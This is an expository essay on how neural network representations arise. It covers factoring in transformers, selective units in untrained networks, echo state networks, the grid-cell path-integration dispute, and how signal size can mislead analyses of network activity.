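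The output layer may be part of the reason. It adds up contributions to a score for each token and then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. The probabilities of independent symbols multiply, so their logarithms add:

log P(token) = log P(symbol 1) + … + log P(symbol 5)

A network can therefore score every token by adding five separate contributions, which suits a factored representation. Shai and colleagues didn't test this explanation. But recurrent networks usually have the same kind of output layer, and their representations also factored, though less sharply. One with 32 units used about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units used about 16.

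### Factoring at a cost to prediction

The researchers then made the processes depend on each other. In one experiment they arranged them in a chain, with each process's behaviour depending on the symbols produced by those before it. The network again used about ten dimensions. This lost no information, because each token reveals all five symbols, and knowing them still allows the beliefs about each process to be revised separately.

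Noise creates a conflict between factoring and prediction. Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones, without marking which. As a simpler example, suppose two independent hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a report of both bits is genuine half the time and random the other half. After a report of "1, 1", the probability that both bits are 1 is 62.5%. Each bit taken alone has a 75% chance of being 1, so a factored representation gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, that both are. This is too low because the factored representation leaves out the fact that the report is either genuine about both bits or random about both.

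The networks first dropped to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, whether the researchers replaced none of the tokens or half of them. When the researchers replaced up to 5% of the tokens, the networks stayed close to the factored form. At 10% and above, the networks gradually added dimensions, which improved their predictions.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward factored representations even when factoring hurts prediction. The early phase of training supports a weaker conclusion, because the network has not yet learned a joint representation and the factored one lowers the loss from its earlier level. Some of the transformers that Gibson and colleagues studied also built a general circuit first and later replaced it with one that had a lower training loss. In both cases, the bias affects the order in which gradient descent finds solutions.

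The experiment is good evidence that factored representations come early, but it doesn't show whether a large model trained for much longer on data whose parts interact would keep them. A network that is still factored after training with little noise may have a lasting bias toward factored representations, or the remaining gain may be too small for training to change it in the time available.

### Face-selective units in untrained networks

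Some structure exists before any training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) studied an untrained, randomly weighted version of AlexNet, a network designed to recognise objects in photographs. They showed it images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object (hands, horns, flowers and chairs), all matched for brightness, contrast, size and position.

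In the layer the researchers examined most closely, an average of about 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. At the significance threshold of 0.001, only about 43 units would be expected to pass by chance. The face-selective units also responded more strongly to new faces than to objects, and less strongly when the researchers scrambled a face or kept only its texture. A classifier trained on these units alone detected faces almost as well as one trained on the whole layer.

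Nothing had selected these units for detecting faces. In one analysis, 465 units were selective for faces, 772 for horns and 7 for hands. Of 1,000 other object categories, 39 had selective units, and categories with simple, distinctive shapes tended to have more. Random filters stacked in layers evidently respond to many shapes, some of which happen to resemble faces or horns.

AlexNet's designers chose its layers to recognise photographs well, so past performance may have influenced its structure even without training. Untrained networks also have limits. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that a readout trained on an untrained network's activity labelled facial expressions correctly only about 16% of the time, which is close to chance.

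### The dispute over number-selective units

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about units that seem to respond to the number of objects in an image. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of the units in one layer of an object-recognition network were selective for number, although the network had never been trained to count. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) then found such units in an "untrained" network, which they made by shuffling the weights of a trained one. The network therefore still had the mix of weight values that training had produced.

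Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by drawing new random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed the same test. They took this as a sign that the test was faulty. It used only 336 images of dots, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three picture styles. With 20 images per combination, the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

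The small sample that Zhang and Wu blame can't be the whole explanation, because at the test's threshold of 0.01, chance alone would make only about 1% of units appear to respond to number. The test also excluded any unit that showed a significant effect of picture style, and adding images makes even tiny effects of style detectable, so more units are excluded. The falling percentage therefore shows that hardly any units respond to number alone, but many could still carry information about it. When Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to recognise number, about 60% of its units passed the test even with 100 images per combination.

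Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, tested how usable the information about number was in untrained and trained networks. They trained a simple readout to judge which of two images had more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time with an untrained AlexNet and 85.4% with one trained on photographs. They then trained a readout to choose the image with the larger proportion of white dots. In the hard cases, that image had fewer white dots, as when 3 of 4 dots are white in one image and 5 of 10 in the other. Accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained one.

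Training on photographs moved the directions for number and proportion further apart in all 12 architectures tested. Object recognition doesn't reward judgements of either quantity, so this separation was probably a by-product, like some of the abilities that animals gain through selection for something else. When Cho and colleagues artificially changed the angle between the directions, readout accuracy barely changed, so high accuracy doesn't show that a network keeps two quantities separate. But when the angle was larger, removing the information about one quantity damaged the readout of the other less.

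### Whether selective units do anything

In all these untrained networks, the judgements about faces or dots came from the researchers' classifier. Nothing the network did depended on the selective units, so they don't meet the definition of a representation. They do show that units can correspond specifically to something in the world without selection or training. Finding a selective unit in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training produced it, unless untrained networks with the same architecture lack such units.

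These units might still help later learning. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, tested this in a network already trained to recognise objects. They trained it to report how many dots an image contained, from one to nine, and its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 99.6%. In the highest layer, only 2.9% of the units that had been selective for number alone kept the same preferred number, while 17% switched to a different number and 80% stopped being selective for number alone. Disabling the units that kept their preference did not reduce the trained network's accuracy.

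*Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Truong et al., 2024) similarly found, by keeping only the units most relevant to behaviour, that number detectors were not critical to how the network as a whole represented number. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that disabling units tests only what a trained network needs, so neither result rules out a role early in learning.

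### Networks with a fixed random core

An echo state network has random internal connections that never change, and only its output layer learns. Comparing it with a fully trained network shows how much performance on a task depends on training the internal connections.

Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, made this comparison on a task with hidden variables. A network received a series of noisy observations and had to work out the value of one variable. The observations could depend on several variables, as the brightness outside depends on both the time of day and the season. The network was given the way the variables interacted but not their values.

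With one variable, the two kinds of network did equally well. With more than one, the fully trained networks reached the best possible accuracy, while the echo state networks reached exactly the accuracy of an observer who keeps a separate belief about each variable and ignores how they interact. This is the same kind of loss as in the two-bit example. The difference remained when both kinds of network had the same number of trainable weights. The echo state networks also sometimes grew more confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulated.

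A random core can therefore hold a useful memory without being trained, just as the recurrent networks in the block task probably held some information from the start. The memory becomes a representation once the output layer learns to rely on it. Using the interactions between variables, however, required training the core.

### Grid cells and path integration

The most disputed case is the firing pattern of grid cells in the brain. A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of a set of places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Nearby grid cells form modules, in which every cell has the same lattice shifted to a different position. An animal has several modules with different spacings. Grid cells support path integration, the ability to track one's position by adding up one's movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington,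 2026) reviews evidence that disrupting grid cells impairs this ability in animals.

In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. If the task alone were enough to produce the grid pattern, these results would show that measured performance can determine internal structure in detail.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position, varying the architecture, learning method and outputs. Most learned to do so to within 10 cm in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Few had grid-like units, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if a single unit scored above their threshold. They had also concentrated on settings known to produce grids, so a broader search would probably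 have found a smaller share of networks with grid-like units.

Whether grids appeared depended on the format of the output. They appeared when networks had to output the activity of simulated place cells and the target for each cell was a peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition. They did not appear when the target was a simple bell curve, with activity strongest at one location and weaker with distance, or when networks had to output coordinates.

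Such a target favours a particular spacing. Suppose we make it by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one with the same total. The strength of its waves at spatial frequency k is then

F(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−s²σ²k²/2)

where σ is the width of the narrow curve and s is how many times wider the other one is. F is zero when k is zero and fades away when k is large, so it peaks in between. If s is 2, the peak is at a wavelength of about 6.5σ. A narrow curve with a width of 10 cm therefore favours waves about 65 cm long, and doubling its width doubles their length. A single bell curve is strongest at k = 0 and favours no spacing. In the trained networks, the grid spacing increased with the width of the target, as this calculation would suggest. Almost every network had only one spacing, unlike an animal.

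Because the target is part of the loss, the grids did help these networks score well. But the loss rewarded more than tracking position, so "path integration" is an incomplete description of what training selected for. Path integration alone did not require grids, since some networks tracked position without them.

### The replies and the current position

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied directly to Schaeffer and colleagues in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher and colleagues argued that hexagonal grids develop in networks that path integrate with non-negative firing rates, and explained the lattice with a mathematical theory of pattern formation. They also reported that their trained networks matched animal recordings significantly better than hand-designed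 models did. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues still argued that researchers had put the grid-like tuning into the networks through their own choices.

Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the grids' dependence on finely tuned settings a fatal problem, since the brain might use those settings. They are more troubled by the ring of inhibition, because a plain bell curve fits real place cells better. Their review argues that the literature now largely agrees that grids result from a combination of path integration, a precise code for position that can be read nonlinearly, and biological constraints such as firing rates being low and never negative.

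An example shows how these causes combine. Suppose an animal has to distinguish 35 positions along a corridor. With one cell per position, it needs 35 cells. With one module that repeats every five positions and another every seven, it needs only 12, because each of the 5 × 7 = 35 positions activates a different pair of cells. A step to the right always moves the activity in each module to the next cell, so the same rule applies at every position. Cells that fired at irregular sets of positions could also reduce the number of cells needed, but the animal would have to learn separately how each combination changes with each movement.

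The task and the constraints together explain far more than the task alone, and leaving out one of these causes usually changes the result. Dorrell and Whittington report that models without path integration can produce hexagonal patterns but not modules of shifted copies, and that some efficient codes for position produce place cells instead. Several modules appear only when the code is read out nonlinearly and the network also path integrates.

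Looking for the task and the constraints at the same time is risky. A reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* distinguishes two uses of such models: supporting a proposal about what grid cells are for when the constraints are already known, and helping to identify the constraints when the purpose is already known. A researcher who is free to adjust both can keep going until grids appear, so the grids are weak evidence for either.

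Recent papers still differ in how much they attribute to the task. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes grid-like patterns as forming spontaneously in a network that learns to predict its own future sensory state. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) obtained both grid and place cells from a network trained to predict its next sensory input, but each unit could only excite or only inhibit others. Simply connecting an earlier kind of network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells did not produce both.

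### Strong signals and useful ones

Even when a feature clearly matters to a network, the amount of activity devoted to it may not reflect how much it matters. *Representation biases* discusses experiments in which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features and tried to give each one an equal role in the task. Simpler features and those learned first took up more of the activity than complex or later ones, even when the networks had learned all of them equally well.

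The loss may not correct such an imbalance. Suppose a network must output a + b. The two features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One unit holds 5a and another holds b, and the output layer divides the first by five before adding them. Both features matter equally to the output, but a accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variation in the hidden activity. A researcher who counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variation would conclude that the network used only one. A table of similarities would also depend almost entirely on a.

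This makes the factoring experiments somewhat less certain, because Shai and colleagues used the same 95% threshold. In the noisy sequences, the remaining 5% of activity in a network with about ten main dimensions could already hold some information about how the processes were linked. Comparing the network's predictions with those of the best possible factored predictor would help to settle whether it does, since a network that did better would have to be using the links.

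Signal size is also less likely to distort the results of interventions. In the network that outputs a + b, one hidden unit's signal is five times as large as the other's, but replacing either unit's activity with its average would add the same error to the output.
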